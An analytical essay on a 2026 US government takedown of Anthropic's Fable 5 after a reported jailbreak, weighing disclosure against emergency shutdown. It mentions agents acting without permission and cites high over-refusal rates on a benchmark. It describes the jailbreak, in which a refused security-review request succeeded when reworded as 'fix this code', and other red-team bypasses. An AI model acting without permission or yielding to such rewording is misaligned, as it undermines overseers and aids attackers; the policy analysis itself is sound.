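A developer can give chosen testers access to a model while it is closed to the public, and CAISI tested Fable 5's new safeguards that way. But the June order required a licence for any foreign person, which left non-American testers much worse off. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, and the EU lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic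 skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

AISI's own case is less clear. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without first giving it to the institute to test, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. It was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out. British officials reportedly saw a wider protectionist trend among US companies, but Anthropic hadn't given a reason, and AISI had recently tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. No evidence links Anthropic's decision to the June takedown. By then AISI had published findings about Mythos 5 agents acting without permission, so the takedown didn't end its work on that model.

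Any decline in outside testing would come at a bad time. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, partly to help developers find jailbreaks.

### Premise 5: people may report less

A security firm that uses Fable 5 every day might find a jailbreak in it. Before June, reporting the jailbreak might have brought the firm thanks and made the model slightly more cautious. Since June, the firm also has to consider that its report could reach the government and lead to the loss of its main tool for weeks, so it might keep quiet. Anonymous reporting would only partly help, and just 3 of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed allow it.

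There are weak signs of this kind of caution. ComplianceHub's *When a Jailbreak Becomes a National-Security Event* advises people who test AI models to restrict who sees their findings, because the findings may now trigger regulatory action. This is one website's advice, and it doesn't show that anyone has followed it. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime" and that companies would not dare to cross the White House. Such companies might hide flaws from the government or report every flaw to stay on good terms with it.

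Asking outsiders for help may also be risky. In *‘Fix this code’*, Kahn (2026) cites an unnamed source who claimed that Anthropic angered the White House by asking Moussouris to review Amazon's report, and that this may have contributed to the order. If that is true, other companies have a reason to keep such reports private.

The best counterexample also comes from Anthropic. After the shutdown, it opened a reporting route for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that is far less restrictive than its older programme for weapons-related jailbreaks. Anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, publish it at a time coordinated with Anthropic, and report the same jailbreak to other affected companies. Gleave attributes the difference to outside pressure on the company. So the takedown seems to have made reporting easier, at least for one model and one kind of harm. A takedown also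 gives a developer's rivals a motive to report its flaws, though perhaps to the government first.

This premise has the least support of the five. It rests on predictions about conflicting incentives, and nobody seems to have compared the number of reports before and after June.

### A flaw that may have no repair

Much of the case for disclosure depends on developers being able to fix the flaws they know about. Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling software flaws, thinks the developer can't fix the jailbreak that led to Fable 5 being taken offline.

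By Moussouris's account, Amazon's researchers took open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and added new code containing vulnerabilities they had planted. Fable 5, which they tested alongside Mythos and Opus, refused to check this code for security problems. But it complied when they wrote "fix this code" instead, and with several manual steps they turned its answers into test scripts for the patches. Moussouris doesn't accept that this got past a guardrail, because defenders routinely find holes, fix them and test the fixes. She concluded that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defence.

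The line is hard to draw because a script that tests a fix can also be used as an attack. For example, a login page might crash when someone enters a password of 10,000 characters. The fix is to reject long passwords, and the test is a short script that sends 10,000 characters and checks that the page doesn't crash. The same script would crash the page on a website that hasn't installed the fix. This probably explains why Moussouris writes of scripts that test patches, while Anthropic says that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Kahn adds that a model has to find vulnerabilities before it can fix them, so an attacker could use the same request to learn where they are.

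Willison (2026), a software developer, sided with Moussouris. He wrote that coding models fix bugs and that security holes are the most important bugs for them to fix.

Her claim is too strong if it means that nobody can block the technique, since Anthropic's new classifier does so almost every time. She was right that blocking it has a downside, which Anthropic concedes. Anthropic lists "fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities in code" among the uses Fable 5's classifiers should allow, and that describes at least part of what Amazon's researchers asked for. It lists developing exploits among the uses they should block. Anthropic hasn't said at which step the new classifier intervenes. Defenders lose something if it blocks only the test scripts, and much more if it blocks the request to fix the code.

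*GlobeBench* (2026), which measures how well models can simulate environments in text, gives a rough idea of how much Fable 5 refuses. The benchmark has nothing to do with hacking, yet Fable 5 refused 1,309 of its roughly 1,630 items (80%), nearly all because a safeguard flagged them as cyber content. Its successor, Fable 5.1, refused 41%, so developers can reduce these refusals. The improvement was uneven, though, and Fable 5.1 still refused 374 of 526 items involving code. The results don't separate out the effect of the June classifier, because Fable 5 already had a very wide safety margin at release.

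Moussouris had the report and could judge it, and her complaint is that the government treated useful behaviour as a threat, not that it was secretive. She wanted the controls lifted, and she also signed an open letter asking for a second look at the analysis behind them. Senator Mark Warner complained about the process in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. He accepted that restrictions on exporting AI models may sometimes be justified, but wanted them to follow a transparent process with clear rules. Better disclosure would partly satisfy Warner, but it would address Moussouris's complaint only if it changed the government's mind.

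If she is right that no good repair exists, a temporary takedown makes little sense. The system would stay off for good, come back with the behaviour intact, or come back with a classifier that hampers defenders. Disclosure would still be useful, because governments could judge whether the behaviour is dangerous enough to justify any of those outcomes. Anthropic's draft scale treats such cases sensibly. It gives the lowest rating to a jailbreak that adds nothing to attackers' existing tools, and can give a higher rating to one that does help them if no repair is in sight.

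### How far the premises go

None of the five premises shows that a takedown reduces no risk, because an unchanged flaw is still harder to exploit when nobody can reach the model. To show that, critics must add that attackers can do the same things elsewhere. Moussouris adds this, pointing to foreign and open-weight models when she writes that the controls do nothing to impede attackers. Her conclusion depends on how capable those other models are, not on whether anyone disclosed the flaw in this one.

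The weaker conclusion, that a takedown reduces risk only while it lasts, follows from the first two premises if the developer doesn't have the details and can't find the flaw on its own. Suppose attackers use a flaw for ten harmful tasks a week. The government takes the system offline for three weeks without telling the developer why, and it comes back unrepaired. The takedown prevents thirty harmful tasks, but attackers then resume at ten a week. If the government had instead given the developer the details and left the system running during a one-week repair, attackers would have completed ten tasks in total. With the silent takedown, the total reaches ten a week after the system returns and keeps rising. Sharing the details and taking the system offline during the repair would have prevented all the harmful tasks, though users would have lost access for a week.

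The other three premises concern harm outside the system: the same flaw in other companies' products, research that stops, and reports that people never send. They are reasons to disclose the flaw to someone, and they apply whether the system is on or off. A government could accept all three and still take the system down first, as long as it then told the developer and the other affected companies what it had found.

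The weaker conclusion fits cases where the government acts on evidence it never shows the developer. Fable 5 wasn't such a case, because Anthropic knew the technique and blocked it before the model came back.

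## The case for taking the system offline first

People who favor taking a system offline first can accept that a shutdown doesn't fix the flaw. They argue that in the first days after a report, neither the developer nor the government knows how much damage the flaw could do. Users lose a few days of service if the flaw turns out to be minor, but leaving a system with a dangerous flaw online may let attackers do damage that no later repair can reverse.

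### Harm that a repair can't reverse

Suppose someone reports on a Friday that a jailbreak may let unskilled attackers break into hospital networks. If the developer closes the endpoint and learns on Monday that the jailbreak is harmless, it can reopen it that afternoon. If the developer leaves the endpoint open until Monday and the jailbreak turns out to be dangerous, attackers may have copied patient records over the weekend, and a new classifier would only prevent further thefts.

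A jailbreak can also get worse quickly. According to CNAS, the UK's AISI built a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours, and within days had extended it to long tasks in which the model works as an agent. AISI's testers are unusually skilled and this jailbreak wasn't universal, but a bypass that looks narrow at first could still become broader within a week.

Assessing a flaw can take longer than that. The review of Amazon's report took about two weeks, and someone had to decide whether Fable 5 would be online in the meantime.

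The weak point in this argument is that downtime can also cause irreversible harm. If a hospital's security team was using the model to look for vulnerabilities in its own network, a shutdown might keep the team from finding the one that attackers use.

### The developer as judge of its own flaw

The developer usually knows its system best, but it also loses money and customers when the system goes offline. When Anthropic called the reported jailbreak minor, hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and the company had filed confidentially to go public, Fox Business reported. Anthropic may well have been right, but officials deciding that Friday had good reason not to take its word for it, especially since the warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic's business suffered.

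The procedure Anthropic has used since June only partly solves this. For the most severe jailbreaks, the company promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately "upon confirmation of severity". Confirming the severity is the slow part, and Anthropic doesn't say who has to confirm it.

Officials have their own interests, and these officials had been fighting with Anthropic for months. That is a reason to give the decision to someone with less at stake than either side. In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided a law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

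### A bypass shown on harmless targets

Amazon's researchers used only known or planted vulnerabilities, so their demonstration harmed nobody. Defenders of the shutdown reply that it still proved the safeguard had failed. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) illustrates this argument with a bear that gets out of its cage and eats two flowers, where the escape matters more than the flowers.

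The argument has a good technical basis. A classifier that allows the request "fix this code" for a file with a well-known vulnerability would probably also allow it for a file with an undiscovered one, because the request looks the same. Responsible testers also have to use harmless targets, so they can't prove that a jailbreak is dangerous by causing real harm with it.

For the same reason, Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is less reassuring than it sounds. A test that every model passes can't show which is the most capable, and a model that finds a vulnerability in a short file may be unable to find one in a million lines of code.

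A failed safeguard isn't enough to justify a takedown. The model must also be able to do something that models already available can't. CNAS notes that AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April, after six hours of testing, and that the model was on the market in June. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

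Mowshowitz would accept the bear argument in many other cases. He rejects it here because he thinks Fable 5 worked as intended when it fixed the code, and he proposes an experiment that could prove him wrong:

1. Take valuable real-world code, still unpatched, in which Mythos found and exploited a hole that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not exploit.
2. Give the code to people who don't know where the hole is or what kind of hole to look for.
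3. Have some of them attack it using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, and others using Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.
4. If the people with Fable 5 do better, the jailbreak gives attackers uplift.

This is a better test than Anthropic's comparison because it uses a target that the weaker models are known to fail on. But it would take time to run, and someone would have to decide whether to keep Fable 5 online in the meantime. The experiment is most useful for deciding when to end a takedown.

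### The administration's reasoning

By the morning of June 12, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was meeting Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and others about Fable 5, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026). A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration felt it had "proof" after the NSA's check.

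Officials also took Anthropic's own warnings seriously. Amodei had likened the dangers of the company's technology to a nuclear bomb. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) quotes a senior White House official as saying that colleagues were baffled when he wouldn't take the system down over a known vulnerability. The challenge is fair, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release without safeguards should expect alarm when someone gets past them.

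An administration official responded to the objection that every model can be jailbroken by telling Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. Models at that level would have to go through the administration first, so that it could make sure the government's national security systems were hardened enough. On this view, a pause has some value even if the developer repairs nothing, because potential victims can use the time to strengthen their defences.

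Officials presented the takedown as temporary. Sacks wrote that the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak, and that "the ball is in Anthropic's court", Tom's Hardware reported.

Much of the rest of the case concerned Anthropic's attitude. Several people told Fox Business that the government had made clear to the company that this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. One official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in its response. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company was overconfident and showed a "lack of seriousness."

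A dismissive company may be slow to repair a flaw, so its attitude is relevant to whether the government needs to step in. But its attitude doesn't show how dangerous the flaw is. If the jailbreak really opened up the full abilities of Mythos, it would have done so whether or not Amodei was polite on the phone.

### Mowshowitz on complying first

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought the order was unjustified and saw no reason to take Mythos 5 down. But in *The Once And Future Fable #2* he argued that Anthropic should have tried to persuade the officials to drop their request and, when that failed, withdrawn Fable 5 while the talks continued.

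Part of Mowshowitz's reasoning is political prudence, which he calls "realpolitik", and it would apply even if the jailbreak were imaginary. The government could force Anthropic to comply, and refusing made things worse. Anthropic could have ended a voluntary withdrawal itself, but only the Commerce Department could lift the order. He guesses that Anthropic would have given in if officials had said outright that export controls were the alternative.

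He also wants to set a precedent. He expects that a company will one day insist its model is fine and be badly wrong, and by then he wants companies to be in the habit of shutting models down before investigating. He would make an exception if the calls had made it very clear that officials knew there was no jailbreak and that a model withdrawn voluntarily might never come back.

The precedent is a real safety argument, but it is about future models. Neither of Mowshowitz's reasons implies that shutting down Fable 5 made anyone safer in June, and he didn't think it had. The habit he recommends also has a drawback, because officials can make poor requests more easily if companies comply with every one. His exception would rarely apply, since officials acting in bad faith seldom make it obvious. A time limit on each request would be a better protection than that exception.

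### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates for Fable 5. Suppose a newly reported flaw has a 10% chance of being serious. If it is serious, attackers use it to cause 50 units of harm a day. Keeping the system offline causes its users 2 units of harm a day.

The expected harm is 10% of 50, or 5 units a day. How much of that a shutdown prevents depends on what else attackers can use. If other tools would let them do 80% of the same harm, shutting this system down prevents only the remaining 20%, or 1 unit a day.

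| | Attackers have no substitute | Other tools allow 80% of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm averted per day | 5 | 1 |
| Cost of downtime per day | 2 | 2 |
| Net benefit of the shutdown per day | 3 | −1 |
| Chance of a serious flaw at which the shutdown breaks even | 4% | 20% |

The flaw is the same in both cases, but the shutdown is worthwhile only in the first. Knowing that a flaw might be terrible is therefore not enough to justify a shutdown. An official also needs a rough idea of what attackers can already do with other models.

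The answer can also change within days. Suppose attackers have no substitute and the developer uses the first three days offline for testing. If the flaw is serious, the testers have an 80% chance of demonstrating it in those three days. If they find nothing, the chance that it is serious falls from 10% to about 2%. The expected harm is then about 1.1 units a day, less than the harm from downtime, and the system should go back online. If they demonstrate serious harm, the shutdown averts 50 units a day and should continue until the flaw is repaired. Even if attackers could do 80% of that harm with other tools, the shutdown would still avert 10 units a day.

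Now suppose the system stays offline for ten days without any such testing, and no substitute is available. The shutdown averts 50 units of expected harm and costs 20, so it is the right decision, but it only postpones most of the harm if the system returns unrepaired. Running for another 100 days would then cause 500 units of expected harm. A repair that stops 99% of that harm would save 495 units, compared with the shutdown's net gain of 30.

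The sums leave out at least two things. An average of 50 units a day could mean steady petty crime or a small chance of a catastrophe, and many people would give up more to avoid the catastrophe. The harm from downtime may also be well above 2 if many of the users are defenders.

### The open letter and the cost to defenders

Within days of the order, security experts published an open letter asking the government to reverse it. Alex Stamos, a former security chief of Facebook, organised the letter, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. The signers included people from Adobe, Zoom and Anthropic's competitor Google.

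The signers argued that any model that writes secure code must be able to recognise insecure code, so the behaviour Amazon found wasn't an offensive ability. They added that other models, including the Chinese model Kimi, could do the same. They concluded that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" without a real risk to justify it.

Most of the signers were judging a report they hadn't seen, as Moussouris, who had read it, acknowledged in Luta Security's post. Their two main claims are also in some tension. Defenders can switch to other models and lose little if those models can do the same work, but if Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are much better, an attacker who gets past Fable 5's safeguards may gain a lot. Both claims hold if the jailbreak gave access only to ordinary abilities, not the exceptional ones. Anthropic says this happened, but most signers couldn't check.

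Security teams probably lost more when Mythos 5 was withdrawn than when Fable 5 was. The signers themselves described Fable 5's protections as so aggressive that security people joked about them on launch day.

There is good evidence that such models help defenders. Mozilla used the earlier Mythos Preview to find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in one release of Firefox, according to Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model*. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, tested the model on its own live code. The model could combine several minor bugs and write code to check whether attackers could exploit them.

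The evidence of actual losses in June is much weaker. In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, said the halt would cut short the early period in which companies could experiment before attackers caught up. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month, so many had barely started. Gloster also warned that a ban on foreign nationals would split security teams that rely on non-US staff. These are informed predictions, and neither she nor the letter's signers pointed to an attack that succeeded because of the shutdown.

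A short pause in finding vulnerabilities may also matter less than it seems, because defenders already had more than they could fix. Security Boulevard (2026) reported that by late May, Mythos Preview had found over 10,000 serious flaws for the more than 50 members of Project Glasswing. Anthropic said in its project update that month, quoted by CyberHoot, that verifying, disclosing and patching flaws now limited progress. A team that already has 200 flaws to patch loses little if it can't look for more for two weeks. Mowshowitz noted that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both still available, were strong enough to help with the patching.

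Some harms of the shutdown affect people outside security teams or continue after it ends. Nolan reported that Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Mowshowitz quotes Stamos telling The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with non-US suppliers because they now had to plan for political risk. Restoring access doesn't cancel those contracts. Alan Woodward, a British professor of cybersecurity, told Scientific American he feared that Chinese companies would capture the market.

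On this evidence, two or three weeks without the models probably hurt defenders, but only modestly. The harm would grow with a longer shutdown, as teams worked through their backlogs and attackers got better tools.

### Measures that could have kept defenders' access

Someone who favours quick action can accept most of the letter and still want to contain the flaw. The signers didn't oppose all enforcement. Their four recommendations included "appropriate time given to remediate" and action only to the "minimal extent necessary", according to Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model*.

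The easiest narrower measure was to leave Mythos 5 alone, since its vetted users gained nothing from the bypass. If officials were worried about Chinese access to Mythos, they could have asked Anthropic to limit it temporarily to a core group of Glasswing members. Mowshowitz thought even that would probably be an overreaction, though not a crazy one.

Anthropic could have sent all of Fable 5's coding requests to Opus 4.8 while it trained the new classifier. Programmers would have had a weaker model, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5. This would have been less secure than a shutdown, because an attacker might have disguised a coding request as something else. CNAS lists another option between repairing the safeguards and cutting off the public, which is to admit only users whose identity the developer has verified. That would have taken longer to set up.

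Later that month, the government used a narrower measure with OpenAI, asking it to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The law firm Steptoe reported that about 20 organisations approved by the White House got the most capable version. The list was secret and nobody could apply. OpenAI complied but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

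Such a list lets some defenders keep using the model, but a small hospital or a volunteer software project is unlikely to be on it. Restricting a model is also easier before release, when nobody's work depends on it yet.

Officials resisted exceptions in June. When the British prime minister asked for British citizens and companies to be exempted, an administration official told the New York Post that exempting even a close ally would be "completely illogical", according to Mowshowitz. If Fable 5's safeguards were inadequate, British users were no safer than Americans. But the refusal also shut out AISI, which had more experience of breaking those safeguards than almost anyone.

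The best argument for a full shutdown is that it takes hours, while narrower measures take days to design and test. That justifies shutting everything down on a Friday night if the danger looks severe enough, but only until a narrower measure is ready. Vetted partners could have had Mythos 5 back within a day or two, but the first of them waited two weeks.

### When an emergency takedown is justified

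A takedown before the facts are settled is justified if it meets four conditions:

1. The flaw could plausibly cause severe harm that attackers couldn't easily cause with other tools.
2. No narrower measure would contain it in the time available.
3. The takedown has a time limit, and extending it requires new evidence.
4. Whoever orders it discloses the evidence to people who can assess the flaw.

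The first condition requires only plausibility because proof would come too late. In the worked example, a 10% chance of serious harm was enough to justify taking the system offline when attackers had no substitute. But the condition has to exclude ordinary jailbreaks, or no model could stay online. CNAS proposes severity criteria much like those in Anthropic's draft scale, and adds whether the jailbreak works on long tasks as well as single questions. Someone could make a rough estimate for each criterion within a day and improve it later.

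The time limit forces officials to review the estimate. Without one, a takedown can continue just because nobody wants responsibility for ending it. The limit also needs an achievable goal. Mowshowitz points out that it was unclear whether the government wanted Anthropic to block one technique or to prevent all jailbreaks. Blocking one technique is probably easy, but preventing all jailbreaks is probably impossible, so a takedown that waits for that would never end.

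The time limit is useful only if people with the right skills have the evidence. Disclosure doesn't have to be public, but it should reach the developer and also testers independent of both the developer and the officials behind the order, who can then judge the severity for themselves.

The June order met these conditions only in part. On June 12, the jailbreak of Fable 5 was plausibly serious, given what the underlying model could do and how little time there had been to test it. But the order also covered Mythos 5 and had no end date, and the government shared its evidence with Anthropic only verbally. Pausing only Fable 5 for a few days, and sharing the NSA's findings with Anthropic's engineers and AISI, would have been much easier to defend.

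## Whether the same flaw remains in other systems and copies

Taking an AI system offline removes only the risk specific to that system. Attackers lose little if they can do the same thing with another model.

The earlier example of the student with the router jailbreak shows how a flaw can remain after a system is taken offline. The paragraph that jailbroke the first chatbot may also work on a rival's chatbot, because its safeguards have the same weakness. Another company's chatbot may explain how to break into the router without any jailbreak. Somebody may also have the first chatbot's weights on their own computer, where the company can't reach them. Telling other developers about the paragraph helps if their safeguards share the weakness, but it does nothing about a chatbot that never refused the question and very little about a copy that someone else controls.

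Weaknesses carry over between models. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that automated attacks got harmful answers from Claude Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of the goals tested and from Fable 5 on 6.1%. Opus 4.8 stayed online in June, so some Fable 5 users probably fell back on a model that was less capable but easier to jailbreak.

### Anthropic's replication tests

The main evidence about Fable 5 covers what other models can do but not whether their safeguards fail. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic tested less capable models on the tasks from Amazon's report. It wrote that "many" of these models could find the same vulnerabilities, and named Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

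Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce Fable 5's demonstration of how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. The company named eight: Kimi K2.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and five of its own models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8).

The change from "many" to "every" may matter. A small model like Haiku 4.5 might write the exploit once someone points out the vulnerability, but fail to find all the vulnerabilities itself. Outsiders can't tell, because Anthropic didn't publish the prompts, the code, the number of attempts or how much help the testers gave. It also didn't name any models from Google or xAI.

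Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a large financial stake in the result. Resilient Cyber's introduction attributes the tests to Amazon, though the same issue later correctly credits Anthropic. Tests by Amazon would be much stronger evidence, since Amazon was the one that raised the concern.

The result is still believable because the task was easy. The models only had to work on code the testers gave them, which contained known or planted vulnerabilities. Anthropic also says GPT-5.5 can do this without any bypass, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic Fable 5 vs OpenAI GPT 5.5 benchmark comparison*. If so, OpenAI had nothing to repair, and a warning about Amazon's technique would have helped it little.

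### Finding a bug without being told where it is

The main objection to Anthropic's tests is that the task was too easy, since an attacker looking for new vulnerabilities has to search a large codebase without hints.

Researchers had already argued about this in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and presented old bugs the model had found in the operating systems OpenBSD and FreeBSD. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort extracted the faulty FreeBSD function and gave it to eight small, cheap models, and all eight found the bug. Fort works for AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities and wants to show that the tools matter more than the model.

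*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the cheap models were told which code to look at and given hints about what to look for. Fort had himself written that his tests did not show models searching a whole codebase.

After a reader raised a different problem, Fort gave six of the models the repaired version of the function, three times each. Only one model recognised every time that the bug was gone, and three reported a vulnerability every time. A model like that will "find" any bug you show it, but in a real search its false alarms will make the real bugs hard to pick out. Anthropic didn't say whether the weaker models in its own tests also flagged harmless code. The exploit demonstration is better evidence in this respect, because someone can run an exploit to see whether it works.

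Semgrep, another security company, tested the objection directly in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave the same OpenBSD and FreeBSD bugs to Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each model had eight attempts at each bug. In the first round, the models got the whole source file and a plain request to find the vulnerability. They named the right function as their main finding in three of 80 attempts.

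In the second round, the models received only the faulty function. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 now explained the FreeBSD bug at least partly in all 16 of their attempts, but Gemini still failed all eight times on the OpenBSD bug. So for some models, most of the difficulty was knowing where to look, and an operating system has far more code to search than a single file.

These models are older than the ones Anthropic named for finding Amazon's vulnerabilities, and Semgrep used one simple prompt. A more determined attacker would write a program that splits the codebase into pieces and asks the model about each one. In *System Over Model*, Fort used a deliberately simple program of this kind to run cheap models over the full FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels, and reported that they found real bugs. clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* puts the cost of finding the FreeBSD bug this way at under $100.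 But when clearbluejar repeated the search on about 50 files with two open-weight models, both seemed to miss the bug at first, though a re-run complicated that result. APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) describes a researcher who also reproduced Mythos-type finds with commercial models and purpose-built software.

The objection is therefore strong when the attacker has only a weak model in an ordinary chat window, and much weaker when the attacker can build or download the right tools. An attacker with those tools also needs the skill to tell real bugs from false alarms. A jailbreak that made a strong model do the whole search by itself would help unskilled attackers most.

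The gap between models may be wider for writing exploits than for finding bugs. In the FreeBSD case, the attack code was too big for the space that the bug allowed, so Mythos Preview split the code across 15 requests. Fort gave the cheap models the same problem, and none of them produced this solution. Several gave other ways around the limit, which he didn't test. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploit development.

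ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 exploitation tasks, gives a rough measure of the gap. According to Resilient Cyber, Mythos succeeded at 157 tasks and GPT-5.5 at 120, or about three-quarters as many. That is close to the 80% in the earlier worked example, where a shutdown was worthwhile only if the flaw had at least a 20% chance of being serious. But these totals weight every task equally, and the tasks that only Mythos can do may be the most harmful.

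This evidence compares Mythos with weaker models. The shutdown was justified only if Amazon's technique also gave people access to Mythos's stronger abilities through Fable 5. Alex Stamos, who organised the open letter against the order, denied this in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*. He said you can't hand Fable 5 the entire Linux kernel and ask for all the security bugs, and that Amazon wasn't claiming otherwise. He added that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration into a fully autonomous attack. Stamos had taken a side, but no public evidence contradicts him on this.

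### The missing experiment

Mowshowitz's proposed experiment would settle the matter better than any of these tests. Testers would attack, without hints, real code that Mythos could exploit and weaker models could not. Suppose one group tries 20 such programs using Fable 5 with Amazon's technique, and another tries the same 20 using Opus 4.8. If the first group breaks into 12 and the second into one, the technique gives access to abilities that the weaker model lacks. If each group breaks into one, Anthropic was right. A result of 12 to one would still overstate how much the technique helps against ordinary targets, because the experiment excludes every program that the weaker models can already exploit.

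Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. Outsiders would now struggle to run one because Fable 5's new classifier blocks the technique almost every time. They would need the model with its June safeguards, which the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI have examined but the public can't use.

A tester could also end up comparing Opus 4.8 with itself without noticing, because Fable 5 can pass refused requests to that older model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, gives an example of how much these handovers affect scores. The testing company Vals AI measured 93% on a set of graduate-level science questions with the handover switched on, but 56% when it counted refusals as failures.

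The closest thing to Mowshowitz's experiment is a contest to find bugs in curl, a widely used program for transferring data. AISLE reported in late August that it had found six new vulnerabilities there after Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems had found none. The contest used real code, and nobody knew in advance where the bugs were. But it compared whole systems, including the software around the models, and AISLE sells one of them. It also didn't involve jailbreaks. The result does suggest that access to the most capable model doesn't by itself determine who finds the most bugs.

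### Copies the developer can't reach

Fable 5 was fairly easy to switch off because Anthropic had never released its weights. Customers also used it through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, but Anthropic could end that access too.

Even then, the company kept using the model internally. The order required a licence for foreign employees, so American staff could keep working with the model, and some must have done so to train and test the new classifier. On June 26, vetted US organisations regained access to Mythos 5, which runs on the same weights, while the public version stayed offline until July 1.

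Some risk remains when only employees and vetted partners can use the model, because an employee could misuse it or someone could steal a partner's login. The risk is much smaller than with Fable 5 open to hundreds of millions of people, and the developer can closely watch the short list of accounts and cut them off later.

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Downloaded copies kept working, and another account posted a mirror of the deleted files on Hugging Face.

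A more recent example is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu, also called Z.ai, released in June 2026 under a licence that lets anyone copy and modify it. If officials had found a dangerous flaw in GLM-5.2 instead of Fable 5, Zhipu could have closed its own service, and the US government could have ordered American companies to stop hosting the model. But anyone who had downloaded the weights could have kept using them, and other hosts might have kept running the model. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many different models, and its *State of AI 2026* (2026) counts 131 providers running models for its customers, up from 78 a year earlier.

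Such a model is also much harder to repair. Zhipu could publish a safer version or a new classifier, but an attacker would keep the old one. Warning potential victims would do more good, because they could fix the software that the model helps people attack.

### Where Fable 5's users went

According to several accounts, the shutdown sent customers to Chinese and open-weight models. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine*, reported that developers and businesses were reconsidering their dependence on US technology. Resilient Cyber wrote that companies had started migrating while Fable 5 was offline, and that Chinese models now handled over 60% of the traffic on the largest neutral marketplace.

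That marketplace is OpenRouter, and the 60% has little to do with the shutdown. Resilient Cyber itself dates the figure to May, before Anthropic had released Fable 5. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Top US Rivals in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported in September that Chinese models had led American ones for 20 weeks in a row, so the lead began in late April.

US companies follow a similar pattern. Park's *Chinese AI models now capture up to 46% of US enterprise token* cites CNBC figures showing that Chinese models had handled at least 30% of US companies' OpenRouter traffic every week since February 8, peaking at 46%. The models cost 60% to 90% less than the leading American ones. In July, when Fable 5 was back, their share was about 60%, according to Bloomberg figures in eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). The rise began four months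 before the shutdown, so price explains it much better than the shutdown does.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to look at June on its own. It used OpenRouter's data to compare developers' weekly traffic in tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Fable 5 went offline late in the second week.

| Developer | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
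|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Zhipu (GLM) | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 25.3% | 22.1% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |

The numbers in *Quantitative Analysis* only weakly support its conclusion that GLM took most of what Anthropic lost. Anthropic lost 3.1 points between the second week and the fourth, but MiniMax, a Chinese developer that nobody had shut down, lost 4.3. The zeros for Zhipu also seem to leave out an older GLM model, which already had 1% to 2% of the traffic in the page's daily counts.

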